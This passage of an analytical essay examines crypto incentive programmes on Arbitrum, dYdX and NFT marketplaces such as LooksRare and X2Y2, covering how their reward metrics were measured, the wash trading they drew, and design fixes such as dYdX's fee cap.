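| Stella | 2.3 | 7.2 | 3.8 | $11 |
| Umami | 3.3 | 10.5 | 10.7 | $1 |

Together, the ten projects gained about $201 million while the rewards ran and still had about $36 million (18%) of it a month or so later. These rough figures are not adjusted for coin prices, and they count some money twice because Gamma put its customers' coins into Camelot and Ramses, among others. A project's gains during the programme were also a poor guide to how much it kept afterwards. Umami gained the least per dollar of rewards and kept everything, while Gamma gained $18 per dollar and lost most of it.

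Balancer spent $1.44 million to have an extra $17.6 million in deposits for about four and a half months. That is about $12 of deposits per dollar spent, but the spending covered only the length of the programme, so the annual cost was roughly 21% of the extra deposits. Camelot's annual cost was about 22%. Trader Joe, which moved its rewards between pools at short intervals, paid more than 100%.

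The first two rates are probably not close by chance. Castle Labs and DefiLlama Research's *Incentive Program Assessments & Recommendations* found that results per dollar converged among projects of the same type. It attributed this to the cost of capital, because farmers compare returns everywhere and every exchange therefore has to offer about the same.

ARDC warns against reading its estimates as absolute values. They may well be too high because, as with PancakeSwap's competing pools, money that moves from an unfunded project to a funded one widens the gap between them by both lowering the first project's total and raising the second's.

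Money and users moved a lot between projects. ARDC found in a separate report that projects whose rewards ended in February or early March lost far more of both than those that kept paying until late March. During the programme, Arbitrum's share of deposits across the major blockchains held at about 6% until mid-February and then fell to about 4%. Its shares of trading rose but later returned to their September 2023 levels. However, a few young projects with unusual products settled at clearly higher levels than before.

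The programme did not pay for itself in transaction fees either. Blockworks' *Do DAO grants really work to stimulate growth?* reports an estimate, from another synthetic control, that the STIP brought Arbitrum $15.2 million in extra revenue, or about 18 cents per dollar spent.

### A second round, with other blockchains as controls

Two more programmes ran in the summer of 2024, with budgets of very roughly 40 million ARB each. One extended funding for earlier recipients. The other, the Long-Term Incentives Pilot Program (LTIPP), was for projects that had missed out, and an elected council chose among them.

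OpenBlock Labs' *Arbitrum LTIPP Efficacy Analysis* compared projects on Arbitrum with the same projects, or the same kind of project, on other blockchains. This avoids a comparison with Arbitrum's own unfunded projects, though other chains run reward programmes too. Exchange deposits on Arbitrum stayed flat when the comparison predicted a fall, and exchanges collected about $7 million more in fees than expected. magicdhz and Carolina, in *Arbitrum*, estimated that each dollar spent on exchanges added $38.64 of deposits and each dollar spent on lending added $12.08 of loans.

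Retention varied with the kind of deposit. OpenBlock Labs found that stablecoin deposits largely stayed after the rewards ended. Deposits in yield aggregators rose from $90 million to $150 million, then fell almost all the way back. More than a month later, they were still about $20 million above the level predicted from other blockchains, so the raw figures somewhat understate how much of the gain remained. Large withdrawals at the end of the programme took more value off Arbitrum than the programme had brought in, mostly as ether going back to Ethereum.

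### The redesign

Token holders then paused rewards for a three-month "incentive detox", from October 2024 to January 2025, to study the results. Castle Labs and DefiLlama Research reviewed all four programmes and found weak retention in each. They blamed much of the weak retention on paying for deposits in markets that were already mature, and on budgets that nobody could change once a programme had started. They recommended smaller, staged payments, common measures of success, and gradual cuts in rewards to see whether users would stay.

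The DeFi Renaissance Incentive Program (DRIP), which had 80 million ARB for four seasons, adopted several of these ideas. A committee could move money between projects every two weeks. Entropy, the firm that runs the programme, wrote in its *DRIP Season 1 Launch Recap* that success should depend on structural changes and "the retention that follows".

The first season, from September 2025 to February 2026, covered only lending markets. Users earned ARB according to their average borrowing over each two-week period (Armani, 2025, *Dune Digest 026*). Under such a rule, a one-day loan earns a fourteenth of what the same loan earns over the full period, so borrowing briefly brings no advantage.

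Season 1 deliberately rewarded looping, the technique that had inflated Compound's figures. The operators intended users to deposit a coin that earns interest, borrow ether or dollars from other people against it, and buy more of the first coin. This gives lenders a genuine borrower, which they did not have when farmers borrowed back their own deposits, but it still inflates total deposits.

The season's headline result, reported in the *DRIP February 2026 Update* (2026), was that each dollar of ARB spent increased the lending markets on Arbitrum by $51, more than in any comparable programme. The operators calculated this by multiplying the total size of the participating lending protocols on all blockchains by the change in Arbitrum's share, then dividing by the dollars spent. For example, if those protocols held $40 billion in all and Arbitrum's share rose by half a percentage point, the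 gain would be $200 million, or $50 for each dollar of the roughly $4 million spent.

Using market share removes the effect of ether's price, which fell by more than half during the season. The measure still includes looped deposits, and it attributes every change in share to the rewards, even changes that would have happened anyway. It is therefore a weaker test than the synthetic controls of 2024, and the $51 is not comparable with their $12.

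Results differed widely between protocols. Arbitrum's *DRIP Season 1* reports that Morpho's market grew by 593% to $270 million, while Dolomite's shrank by 60%. Exchange liquidity for the new assets rose from $20 million to a peak of $120 million, then fell as the money moved to other projects on the chain. The operators conceded that a compressed schedule had probably hurt retention in the ether markets, and concluded that rewards work best when a market is just starting.

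They planned a second season for April 2026, but Entropy Advisors (2026) were still designing it in July. One participant in the debate over *Extending DRIP's Mandate* wanted a firm date and regular public reports before agreeing to another year. In October, Entropy proposed merging the three remaining seasons into one programme for a single stablecoin, Global Dollar, and adding 100 million ARB to the remaining 65 million or so, according to EconoTimes' *ArbitrumDAO Starts On-Chain Vote on 100 Million Arbitrum (ARB) Plan* (2026). Voting was due to close on 12 November.

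### Is leaving a form of gaming?

A depositor who leaves on the last day of a rewards program has still provided the liquidity he was paid for and borne the risk of divergence loss. Temporary deposits can also be what a new exchange needs, because they let traders try it. Uniswap's rewards kept its pools very deep for two months, and depositors then seem to have left about half the money in to earn fees.

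Whether this counts as gaming depends on who was paying, and for what. Arbitrum's token holders wanted more money and users on Arbitrum, and had little reason to care which exchange got them. When a farmer moves $1 million from Balancer to Camelot because Balancer's rewards have ended, Camelot's metric rises by $1 million, but Arbitrum gains none of the growth the metric was meant to track. Something similar happens when a farmer enters a new pool for its first day, collects the richest rewards and leaves before many traders have arrived.

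The first reading fits most depositors better. The farmer who moved to Camelot supplied its traders with $1 million of liquidity and concealed nothing. The token holders lost out because each project was measured separately, while they cared about the total. DRIP's use of market share is a sensible but incomplete correction.

The projects themselves came closer to gaming. They had reason to look successful to the token holders who might fund them again, and they controlled the numbers. ARDC reports that some held back their ARB and then sharply raised rewards as the deadline approached, since they gained nothing by returning unspent tokens. About 35% of recipients never posted a final report. Some teams told ARDC that projects had cut their fees to a minimum to meet their targets, forcing competitors to match prices at which none of them could make a profit.

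## dYdX: three reward formulas on one exchange

Rewards for trading are easier to game than rewards for deposits, because one person can take both sides of a trade. dYdX, an exchange for crypto derivatives, has paid its users under three main formulas since August 2021. That makes it the closest thing on record to a before-and-after test of metric design, though not a clean one, because its fees, software and token price also changed.

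dYdX deals mainly in perpetual contracts, which are bets on a coin's price with no expiry date. Each contract has a long side, which gains when the price rises, and a short side, which loses the same amount. Traders call the total value of contracts still open the open interest. Both sides must keep collateral at the exchange for as long as their positions are open. A market maker posts offers to buy and sell and waits for others to accept them. The trader who accepts is the taker, and usually pays the higher fee. Exchanges quote fees in basis points, each worth 0.01% of the trade.

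### Fees multiplied by open interest

dYdX Foundation's *Trading Rewards* gives the original formula for a trader's score:

score = f^0.7 × d^0.3

Here f is the total fees the trader paid in an epoch of about four weeks, and d is the trader's average open interest. The formula is what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. At the end of each epoch, the exchange divided 3,835,616 DYDX tokens among traders in proportion to their scores.

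The exchange sampled open interest once a minute, at a random moment, so a position that lasted a few seconds would usually not be counted. Because the formula multiplied the two factors, a trader with no open interest scored zero, however much they paid in fees. The Foundation, which oversees the token, described both factors as "hard/expensive to game".

They were expensive, but the rewards could be worth more. Suppose someone controls accounts A and B, and A buys $3 million of contracts from B. Whatever the price does, one account gains what the other loses. If each position is ten times its collateral, the two accounts together tie up about $600,000, plus a cushion for price swings. A then trades back and forth with B to run up fees, while keeping its average position at $3 million.

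Suppose also that DYDX is worth $10, which makes the pool worth $38.4 million, and that the other traders together pay $10 million in fees and hold $300 million of open interest, with the same ratio of fees to open interest for each trader. Takers paid at least 5 basis points, and makers with high volume paid nothing. The results below assume A pays the 5-basis-point minimum.

| Fees A pays | Self-trading volume | Value of A's tokens | Profit before the cost of collateral |
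| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $20 million | $76,000 | $66,000 |
| $100,000 | $200 million | $380,000 | $280,000 |
| $1.7 million | $3.4 billion | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| $5 million | $10 billion | $5.1 million | $0.1 million |

Profit peaks at around $1.7 million in fees. The first dollars of fees earn the most, because an extra dollar raises the score by 0.7 × (d/f)^0.3, which grows without limit as f approaches zero. Anyone with an open position and few trades could therefore profit from paying some extra fees. A higher fee rate would not have prevented this, because fees enter the formula in dollars, and the faker would need fewer trades to reach the same score.

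The Foundation also said that a trader who splits his activity between accounts earns less, but this is true only if the accounts have different ratios of fees to open interest. If he puts half his fees and half his open interest in each of two accounts, his total score is the same as with one account, because the exponents add up to one.

### The first month and the exclusions

dYdX launched its token on 3 August 2021. According to dYdX Foundation's *Review of Epoch 0* (2021), one trader was clearly wash trading by 29 August, with about $1.7 billion of volume in the contract on COMP, Compound's token. The whole exchange was then trading about $5.9 billion a week. At 5 basis points, that trader's fees would have come to about $850,000.

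He received no trading rewards for it. The Foundation asked dYdX Trading Inc., the company that ran the exchange, to look for wash traders from the start of the epoch. It identified 80 addresses and removed them from the calculation, along with their fees and open interest, so they did not dilute anyone else's share. The company could do this because it calculated the scores itself and paid out only after the epoch ended.

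The risk of exclusion changes the calculations in the table, since an excluded trader has already paid his fees. Someone who spends $100,000 to earn $380,000 still makes a profit on average unless the chance of exclusion is above 74%. For someone who spends $1.7 million to earn $2.6 million, a 35% chance removes the expected profit. This kind of enforcement deters the largest fakers first, and they are also the easiest to spot.

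The Foundation's later reviews, from *Epoch 1* (2021) and *Epoch 2* to *Review of Epoch 30*, show how the exclusions dwindled.

| Epoch ending | Addresses excluded | Traders rewarded | DYDX shared out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 August 2021 | 80 | 20,460 | 3.84 million |
| 28 September 2021 | 22 | 9,979 | 3.84 million |
| 26 October 2021 | 8 | 11,175 | 3.84 million |
| 23 November 2021 | 0 | 8,502 | 3.84 million |
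| 12 April 2022 | 14 | 7,024 | 3.84 million |
| 10 May 2022 | 0 | 6,546 | 3.84 million |
| 2 August 2022 | 0 | 6,060 | 3.84 million |
| 17 January 2023 | 0 | 2,931 | 2.88 million |
| 29 August 2023 | 0 | 5,367 | 1.58 million |
| 19 December 2023 | 0 | 5,611 | 1.05 million |

*Epoch 4* (2021) and *Epoch 5* report that the company also found no wash traders in the two epochs after November 2021. *Review of Epoch 12* (2022) mentions four wash traders in the epoch that ended in early July 2022. Part of the later decline in rewards came from a March 2023 vote to cut them by 45%, reported in FXStreet's *DYDX slashes trading rewards in half* (2023).

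The early exclusions probably discouraged wash trading. But the company removed only what it considered "clear" wash trading, so the remaining traders had an incentive to learn what counted as clear.

### What the exponent on fees does

Traders could also chase the rewards without trading with themselves, by buying from one stranger and selling to another a few minutes later. A trader who did this would pay the fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, but nobody would exclude him because he would look like any other short-term trader.

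Thomas Cintra and Max Holloway of Xenophon Labs, a research group with a grant from dYdX, modelled traders who choose their fees to maximise profit. As dYdX Foundation's *Review of Epoch 8* (2022) summarises it, total fees in their equilibrium are roughly proportional to the exponent on fees. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the pool be worth V, let the exponent be a, and let trader i have a small share s_i of the total score. If he raises his fees f_i by 1%, his score rises by about a%, so he earns an extra 0.01 × a × s_i × V at a cost of 0.01 × f_i. He stops when these are equal, at

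f_i = a × s_i × V

The shares add up to one, so total fees come to aV. With an exponent of 0.7, reward-seekers pay 70 cents in fees for each dollar of tokens, and the other 30 cents is their return for tying up collateral. Trading volume is aV divided by the fee rate, so it does not depend on honest demand. The same is true in the simpler contest with wash traders alone. In the epoch that ended in January 2022, dYdX Trading cut fees by up to 66%. At the full cut, the same spending on fees would buy almost three times as much volume.

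Xenophon Labs' model also accounts for the rise in dYdX's trading volume towards the end of each epoch. By then, traders had a much better idea of the token's price and of what everyone else had paid in fees. They could use the group's published code to calculate how much to spend themselves.

By early 2022 the exponents were 0.67 for fees and 0.28 for open interest, because token holders had voted to give some weight to staked DYDX (tokens a trader has locked up). Xenophon Labs found little evidence that rewarding open interest had helped the exchange grow in the long run. Its *DRC* (2022) proposed exponents of 0.80 and 0.15, and predicted that taker fees would rise by 19%, the same percentage as the fee exponent. The proposal passed in April 2022 with 82.5% of the votes. If the model is right, the change raised the fees the exchange collected per dollar of tokens it gave out from 67 cents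 to 80, but it did nothing to prevent gaming.

The prediction never had a fair test. According to the dYdX Foundation, dYdX Trading began an open-ended "fee holiday" on 10 May 2022, the same day the new exponents took effect. The market was also shrinking, and volume had fallen from $63 billion to $32 billion between the previous two epochs.

### Rewards for market makers

dYdX shared out another 1,150,685 DYDX per epoch among market makers. Chan (2023), in *dYdX*, gives the formula as it stood by mid-2023, which in outline is

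score = (depth / spread)^y × uptime^5 × (maker volume)^z

Depth is the dollar value of a maker's offers, and spread is their distance from the middle of the market. An offer of $100,000 placed 2 basis points from the middle counted as much as an offer of $1 million placed 20 away. Offers counted only if they were within 20 basis points of the middle for bitcoin and ether, or within 40 for other coins. The maker had to offer both to buy and to sell, because the formula used the smaller side.

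Uptime is the share of the epoch in which the maker had qualifying offers on both sides. Because uptime is raised to the fifth power, a maker present 90% of the time keeps 59% of the score, and one present half the time keeps 3%. Maker volume is the value of the offers that takers accepted. For bitcoin and ether, y was 0.15 and z was 0.85. For other coins, y was 0.35 and z was 0.65.

Until May 2022, the reward score did not include maker volume. Makers needed a minimum share of maker volume to qualify, at first 5%, then 1% and later 0.25%. A maker who met that minimum could earn rewards by posting large orders near the limit on distance from the mid-price, where takers seldom reached them. When Chan looked at the bitcoin order book in May 2023, most of the volume on offer was within 10 basis points of the mid-price, and orders further out still qualified for rewards.

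Before the change, the risk firm Chaos Labs studied the results in *dYdX Maker Liquidity Rewards Distribution Report* (Goldberg and Haimowitz, 2022) and found one low-volume account whose share of the score was about 18 times its share of volume. Two makers also earned most of the rewards in epoch after epoch, even as the number of eligible addresses grew from 8 to 44. Wintermute, a market maker on dYdX with an obvious interest in the outcome, complained that the formula favoured the wrong kind of liquidity.

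These distant offers were real, and a taker could have accepted them at any time. They are useful when a very large order or a sudden crash uses up the nearer ones. But a maker can supply them cheaply because he rarely has to trade. Under this formula, the exchange paid for a great deal of standby liquidity when it mainly wanted offers close to the market price.

Goldberg and Haimowitz compared three fixes. One used the geometric mean of a maker's share of the score and share of volume, which would reduce a reward from 18 times the maker's share of volume to about four times. But when applied to past epochs, it sometimes gave a single maker 60 to 70% of the pool. Another capped each maker's reward at two or three times his share of volume and redistributed the rest by volume. This tied rewards closely to trading, but some accounts then received 100 to 250 times what their old scores would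 have earned. Goldberg and Haimowitz considered the cap easier to manipulate, presumably because a maker can create volume by accepting his own offers.

The third formula, Wintermute's, put exponents of 0.45 on maker volume, 0.35 on depth and spread, and 0.2 on staked tokens. Under it, the top two accounts would still have taken 78% of the rewards, compared with 80.5% under the geometric mean. Goldberg and Haimowitz also simulated 10,000 epochs with some makers deliberately gaming the score. In the simulations, one maker was less likely to take most of the pool under the geometric mean. The historical data did not always show this, so they planned to make their simulated gamers more realistic.

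Token holders adopted Wintermute's weights almost unanimously in May 2022. They left out the cap, partly because makers might behave worse after reaching it. The exponent on volume had risen well above 0.45 by the time Chan suggested rewarding volume alone in mature markets. The increase shifted rewards from offers that nobody accepted towards trades, which a maker can fake by paying the taker's fee.

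### Why a fee cap defeats self-trading

In 2023 dYdX moved to its own blockchain, dYdX Chain, with a new reward rule. dYdX's *v4 Deep Dive* (2023) lists "Self-trading should not be profitable" as the rule's first goal. The software would pay the trader in DYDX immediately after each trade, instead of sharing out a fixed pool every four weeks. The reward could not exceed 90% of the net fees on that trade, and unused tokens would stay in the treasury.

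The proof that self-trading then loses money takes only a few lines. Suppose that one person controls both sides of a trade worth q dollars. The taker account pays a fee at rate t. The maker account receives a rebate at rate r, which is smaller than t. One account's gain on the contract is the other's loss, so only fees and rewards matter. The exchange keeps a net fee of

n = (t − r) × q

and pays a reward of at most 0.9n. The self-trader's overall result is therefore at most 0.9n − n = −0.1n, a loss of at least a tenth of the net fee.

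Traders never receive more than 90 cents in rewards per dollar of net fees, so trading more only increases their loss. This does not depend on the token's price or other traders' behaviour, as it would under a fixed pool.

The 90% cap on rewards has to apply to the taker fee minus the maker rebate, because a cap based on the full fee can make self-trading profitable. With a taker fee of 5 basis points and a maker rebate of 1.1, someone who trades $1 million with himself pays $500 and gets back $110, for a net fee of $390. His reward can be at most $351, so he loses at least $39. If the cap were 90% of the full $500, he could receive $450 and make a profit of $60.

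The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The reward is worth no more than its calculated value. Someone who receives tokens at an outdated price could make a profit when the market price has already risen.
- None of the net fee finds its way back to the trader. On dYdX Chain, fees go to the validators who run the network and can be passed on to people who stake DYDX with them. If all the fees reached stakers, someone with more than 10% of the stake would recover enough to make self-trading pay under a 90% cap.
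- The trades bring no other advantage. High volume also qualifies a trader for lower fees on his honest trades, and a coin's promoters may want its market to look busy.
- No other programme rewards the same trades.

dYdX took care over the second assumption. By mid-2025, according to dYdX Operations Services' *dYdX Trading Rewards*, the formula subtracted the largest possible maker rebate and, for most traders, the largest commission that anyone could earn for referring them. It then removed the share of revenue that went elsewhere and multiplied the remainder by a constant, C, which was 0.5. In the worked example, a trader pays $400 in fees on $1 million of trades and receives $18. Even if he had collected the full rebate of $110 and the referral commission of $200 through accounts of his own, he would have lost $72.

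### Launch points bring wash trading back

The last assumption failed almost immediately. A reward below the fee is in effect a discount, and the sponsors of a launch programme did not think a discount was enough to persuade people to move to a new chain. In a proposal on Goverland, a governance voting site, they offered early users another $20 million in DYDX over about six months. The programme awarded users points for activity and divided a fixed sum among them each season in proportion to their points.

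This restored the old contest, but with most of the cost of self-trading already refunded. Under a 90% cap, a self-trader who receives the full reward loses only 10 cents per dollar of net fees, so points worth more than 10 cents make him a profit. If C is 0.5, he needs more than 50 cents. In the second season, according to Chaos Labs' *dYdX Chain*, traders paid $5.4 million in fees and the programme paid out $5 million, about 93 cents per dollar of fees. Some of that money went to market makers and to contests for trading profit, so the average taker earned less than that per dollar, but there was still little room before self-trading became profitable.

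Chaos Labs, which ran the programme, expected wash trading and announced in *dYdX v4 Launch Incentives* that it would search for it at the end of every season. Its *dYdX Chain Launch Incentives Program Wash Trading Detection* describes the method, which treats each trader as a point and each trade as an arrow from one trader to another. A program searches for closed loops of trades that create a lot of volume but change ownership little. In an extreme example, four colluding traders create 19 units of volume in six trades and end up with the positions they started with. Staff review suspicious accounts by hand before removing their trades from the rewards.

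Chaos Labs found $0.5 billion of wash trading in the first season, 5.4% of the $9.8 billion total. Eleven of the 2,357 traders, about 0.5%, were responsible, averaging about $45 million each. These figures cover only detected loops, so they leave out anyone who traded with strangers to collect points.

Season 2 volume on the new chain was $33 billion, compared with $26 billion on the old exchange over the same period. Open interest on the new chain was only $80 million at the end of the season. If the season lasted about six weeks, average daily volume was roughly ten times open interest. In October 2021, the old exchange had $3.1 billion of daily volume and $1.3 billion of open interest, a ratio of a little over two. Trading for points would produce a high ratio, but so would ordinary short-term trading.

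### The rewards in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 dYdX added another programme, Surge, with up to $20 million over nine months. Half of it was for taker fees, according to the launch announcement (dYdX, 2025), so a fixed pool was again running alongside the capped reward. On 26 September token holders ended the capped reward by setting C to zero (date from Blockchain.News, *dYdX Governance Passes Proposal 284*, 2025).

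The replacement defeated the purpose of the cap. In October, people who traded through the website, the mobile app or Telegram got back 100% of their fees in DYDX and shared another $1 million in proportion to the fees they had paid, according to dYdX's *Fee-Free Trading & $1M Rewards* (2025). A self-trader would have recovered all his fees, so any share of the $1 million would have been profit. Makers in the top tier also received a rebate of 1.1 basis points, so a self-trade of $1 million between a website account and a top-tier maker account would have earned $110 even without the extra pool. The only remaining obstacle was detection, and dYdX announced that Chaos Labs would monitor for wash trading.

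dYdX cut the rebate to 50% in November and ended the $1 million pool in December (dYdX, 2025). These changes made self-trading slightly unprofitable again. A self-trader with both accounts in the top tier would pay 2.5 basis points, get half of that back, and collect 1.1 basis points as a maker, for a loss of $15 per $1 million traded.

Token holders renewed Surge for the first half of 2026 with $6 million, according to Polkachu's *Prop 331*, and the rewards moved away from fees. In March, dYdX's *Surge Season 12 and Affiliate Booster Program Are Live* listed a $50,000 contest for trading profit, free trading in two markets, and payments to traders whose positions had been liquidated. The next season's $50,000 went to the 100 addresses with the largest liquidation losses (Polkachu's *Prop 383*). A trader can easily produce a profit or a loss in one account by taking the opposite position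 in another, but an average payment of $500 gives them little incentive to do so.

It is unclear how much trading the cap could sustain by itself, because other rewards ran alongside it for much of its life. Volume on dYdX Chain exceeded $270 billion in 2024, when most of the launch programme ran. The dYdX Foundation's *dYdX Ecosystem Report H1 2026* (2026) puts total volume from launch to mid-2026 at $406 billion, with $66.3 million in fees. Volume therefore averaged at most about $7.5 billion a month in 2025 and the first half of 2026, compared with more than $22 billion a month in 2024 and $92 billion in a single epoch in late 2021.

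The 2021 figure came from a boom and from a fixed reward pool that paid traders to run up fees, so the decline does not measure lost honest trade. By 2025, newer exchanges such as Aster were competing for the same customers. The token also fell from $2.42 in March 2023 to about $0.15 in spring 2026, so the same number of tokens would have attracted far less trading under any formula.

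## LooksRare, X2Y2 and Blur: rewards for trading digital collectibles

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a blockchain record of who owns a particular item, usually a digital picture. Each NFT is unique, so an owner can sell one to his own second account at any price he likes, and there is no standard market price to compare it with.

Reuters' *Unreal demand?* describes a "Meebit", an NFT of a cartoon figure, that its seller bought back for about $49.6 million five minutes after selling it. A self-trader on dYdX had to tie up collateral and trade back and forth for weeks to reach that kind of volume, whereas an NFT trader needs only one transaction. The network's fee for processing it, called gas, doesn't depend on the price.

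### A daily pool for volume

Rarible was the first marketplace to pay users for trading NFTs, according to Delphi Digital's *LooksRare vs X2Y2*. It split its RARI tokens equally between buyers and sellers, and its share of NFT trading reached 41% in December 2020, mostly through wash trading. When the rewards lost their value, traders moved to OpenSea, which paid no rewards and had 98% of the market by early January 2022.

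LooksRare opened on 10 January 2022 with much the same rule as Rarible. According to the wallet provider imToken, it set aside 2,866,500 of its LOOKS tokens a day for the first 30 days and divided them among buyers and sellers in proportion to their share of the day's trading volume. It charged a marketplace fee of 2%, compared with 2.5% at OpenSea.

Delphi Digital puts the value of the daily reward pool at $5.7 million to $14.3 million. If wash traders can enter freely, total volume should rise to the value of the pool divided by the cost of faking each dollar of volume, which here gives $285 million to $715 million a day. NFTgators reported average daily volume of about $550 million for the first phase, and Fortune (2022) reported over $800 million on 19 January. Wash traders may have misjudged the total that day. Some also got part of their fees back, because LooksRare passed its fee income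 to people who staked LOOKS.

The staking arrangement gave LooksRare's team a reason to tolerate fake trades, because about a third of the fee income for stakers went to the treasury, early investors and the team. In February the team moved about $30 million of ether to personal wallets.

### One wash trade, from purchase to reward

A wash trader starts by buying an NFT with one account, often on the day he means to use it. He then sends ether to a second account, which buys the NFT from the first at a high price. The accounts trade it back and forth, claim their LOOKS, sell them and usually collect the proceeds in one place. He may not need much money of his own, because, as *A Game of NFTs* points out, he could use a flash loan, which he would take out and repay within a single transaction.

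In one case from that study, two accounts traded the same NFT eight times in less than an hour, for a total of 5,734 ether, or about $19.3 million. LooksRare's fee of 114.65 ether and the gas of 0.36 ether cost them about $388,000, or 2 cents per dollar of volume. They claimed 388,641 LOOKS worth $1.49 million, or 7.7 cents per dollar of volume, which left a profit of $1.1 million.

The NFT's creator got nothing, but many collections pay their creator a royalty on every resale. A royalty would have changed the result as follows.

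| Royalty | Paid to the creator | Wash trader's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $1,105,000 profit |
| 2.5% | $484,000 | $621,000 profit |
| 5% | $967,000 | $138,000 profit |
| 7.5% | $1,451,000 | $346,000 loss |

This was an unusually good day for the trader. At the price he got for his LOOKS, the daily pool was worth $11 million. That pool would have paid 2 cents per dollar traded at the first month's average daily volume of $550 million, just enough to cover the fee, so even a small royalty would have meant a loss.

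Wash traders therefore chose collections without royalties. BeInCrypto's *LooksRare surpasses OpenSea in trading volume via wash trading* attributes $4.4 billion of wash trades to Meebits and $2.9 billion to Terraforms, both royalty-free. Some traders made little effort to hide their wash trades. *Non-fungible token transactions* (Cho, Serneels and Matteson, 2022) reports that one Meebit changed hands 32 times between the same two wallets on 17 January.

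### Who made money

*A Game of NFTs* calculated profits, after marketplace fees and gas, for 457 confirmed wash trading operations on LooksRare and 113 on Rarible. Of these, 365 on LooksRare (80%) and 107 on Rarible (about 95%) made money. Faking trades to raise an NFT's price before selling it to a stranger was much less reliable. On three marketplaces without rewards, about half of such resales lost money after fees.

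The study's total gain for LooksRare, $417 million, cannot be right. Its data end on 18 January, LooksRare's ninth day of trading. Even at the token's peak price of about $7, nine days of rewards were worth only about $180 million, before deducting any fees. Double counting is the likely explanation. The study credited each operation with the next reward its accounts claimed, so if an account traded several NFTs and then claimed once, the same tokens would be counted several times. This would also make some losing operations look profitable, so the 80% figure is probably too high.

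The study left out 75 operations that never claimed a reward. Counting them all as losses lowers the success rate to 69%, though some of those traders may have claimed after the data ended. The $1.1 million trade looks plausible because its share of the pool implies that about $143 million was traded that day, and LooksRare's trading volume exceeded $100 million in its first 24 hours.

### How much of the volume was fake

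*The Dark Side of NFTs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) followed 285 popular collections and found that wash trading events peaked on 11 January 2022, one day after LooksRare opened. Nearly 93% of that day's transactions in Meebits, the collection with the most wash trading events, took place on LooksRare. Yet the paper classed only $8.9 million of trading, or 0.12% of the total, as fake.

Other studies put the figure for LooksRare at 85% or more. *A Game of NFTs* looked for NFTs that returned to an earlier owner, then required evidence that the accounts belonged together, such as a common source of funds, a common destination for the proceeds, or no net gain or loss from the trades. *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum* (Alsie L., 2022) presents a looser test by hildobby, a data scientist at the investment firm Dragonfly. It flags a trade if the buyer and seller are the same account, if they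 also made the reverse trade, if an account bought the same NFT three times, or if the same wallet first funded both sides. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) searched for closed loops and repeated repurchases, and also covers X2Y2, a rival that opened in February 2022.

| Source | Period | LooksRare volume classed as fake | X2Y2 volume classed as fake |
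| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A Game of NFTs* | To 18 January 2022 | 85% | Not yet open |
| Alsie L. | To December 2022 | 98% | 87% |
| Niu and colleagues | 2022 to 2023 | 94.5% | 84% |

Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.12% is an outlier, probably because they took their prices from OpenSea's records, in which many sales made elsewhere may appear as transfers with no price. *A Game of NFTs* found $2.1 billion of wash trading in Meebits alone, more than 200 times Chen and colleagues' total for all 285 collections.

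The remaining differences are what the methods would lead one to expect. A test that requires proof of common ownership misses traders who hide the link between their accounts, for example by funding each one through a large exchange. *NFTDisk* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that automatic methods give only a lower bound on wash trading, since wash traders learn to avoid the patterns that programs look for. Hildobby's three-purchase rule can overcount, because it may catch an honest dealer who buys the same item repeatedly.

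Whether we count trades or dollars matters more than any of this. By hildobby's test, wash trades were 25% of LooksRare's trades but 98% of its volume. Across all NFT trading on Ethereum, they were about 1.5% of trades and almost 45% of volume. LooksRare rewarded dollar volume, so wash traders made a few very expensive trades. The number of trades was a much better measure of honest use, though it would probably have been as bad as volume if LooksRare had rewarded it instead.

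### Smaller rewards, lower fees and excluded collections

LooksRare had planned from the start to cut its rewards in stages. After 30 days the daily pool fell to 1,361,588 LOOKS, or 47% of its original size, and average volume fell to about $150 million, or 27% of its earlier level. The larger drop in volume can be explained by the token's price. LOOKS lost more than 60% of its value after the news of the team's $30 million, and the two changes together would cut the pool's dollar value by about 80%.

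The share of fake volume barely moved at first, and Niu and colleagues found that it stayed above 92% through April 2022. If honest trade was about 3% of volume in January, as Delphi Digital's figures suggest, it came to roughly $16 million a day, which is still only 11% of $150 million. Wash trading would have been unprofitable at any volume only if the reward pool had been worth less than the 2% fee on honest trade, or about $330,000 a day. Even after an 80% drop from its first-month value, the pool was still worth roughly $1 million to $3 million a day.

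In May the pool shrank again, to about 537,000 LOOKS a day, and the fake share began to fall substantially. It was 69.5% by January 2023, down from a peak of 98.2%. But volume still followed the reward closely. In autumn 2022, with LOOKS at $0.20, the daily pool was worth about $107,000, and LooksRare's fees in October averaged $97,000 a day.

Cho and colleagues report that LooksRare also raised its fees and limited daily rewards, but that many people continued to wash trade. The fee increase is doubtful, since Delphi Digital still reported a 2% fee later that year.

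X2Y2 at first paid no rewards for trades, but later made fake trades very cheap. At its launch, X2Y2 (2022) called wash trading the most serious of LooksRare's problems and promised "No Trading Mining", meaning no rewards for trades, but it was paying them later that year. According to Footprint Analytics' *Wash Trading Profitability* (2022), X2Y2 shared out a fixed number of tokens each day in proportion to the fees each trader had paid, and passed all the fees to people who staked its token.

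In July 2022 X2Y2 cut its fee from 2% to 0.5%. As with dYdX's fee cut, traders could then generate more volume for the same fees, in this case four times as much. The daily reward pool was 625,000 tokens, worth about $106,000 at that summer's prices of around $0.17. If traders enter until total fees equal the rewards, that pool supports $5.3 million of daily volume at a 2% fee and $21 million at 0.5%. X2Y2's volume regularly passed OpenSea's from late July, and Delphi Digital's *X2Y2 Volume Surges Despite Downturn Due To Wash Trading* gives wash trading as the main reason.

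Wash trading cost even less for traders who staked tokens, because someone with a tenth of the stake got back a tenth of every fee he paid. According to CoinGecko, X2Y2 also rebated all platform fees at one stage, which left gas as the only cost. dYdX later subtracted such refunds before capping its rewards.

Staking carried its own risk. Footprint Analytics found that seven of X2Y2's top ten wash traders made a profit between May and November 2022, and that the outcome depended mainly on when each trader sold. One trader earned 56,259 extra tokens by staking but lost $131,770 because the token's price had dropped by the time he withdrew.

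Excluding certain traders or collections was difficult. Rarible tried to block wash traders' addresses and failed, as one would expect when anyone can open a new account for free. Minted, another marketplace, gives no rewards for trades in collections without royalties. This makes wash trading more expensive for most people, but creators who trade their own collections pay the royalties to themselves. The rule also works only while marketplaces enforce royalties. X2Y2 made them optional in August 2022 to compete with a rival that charged none, and LooksRare then dropped them and gave creators part of its fee instead.

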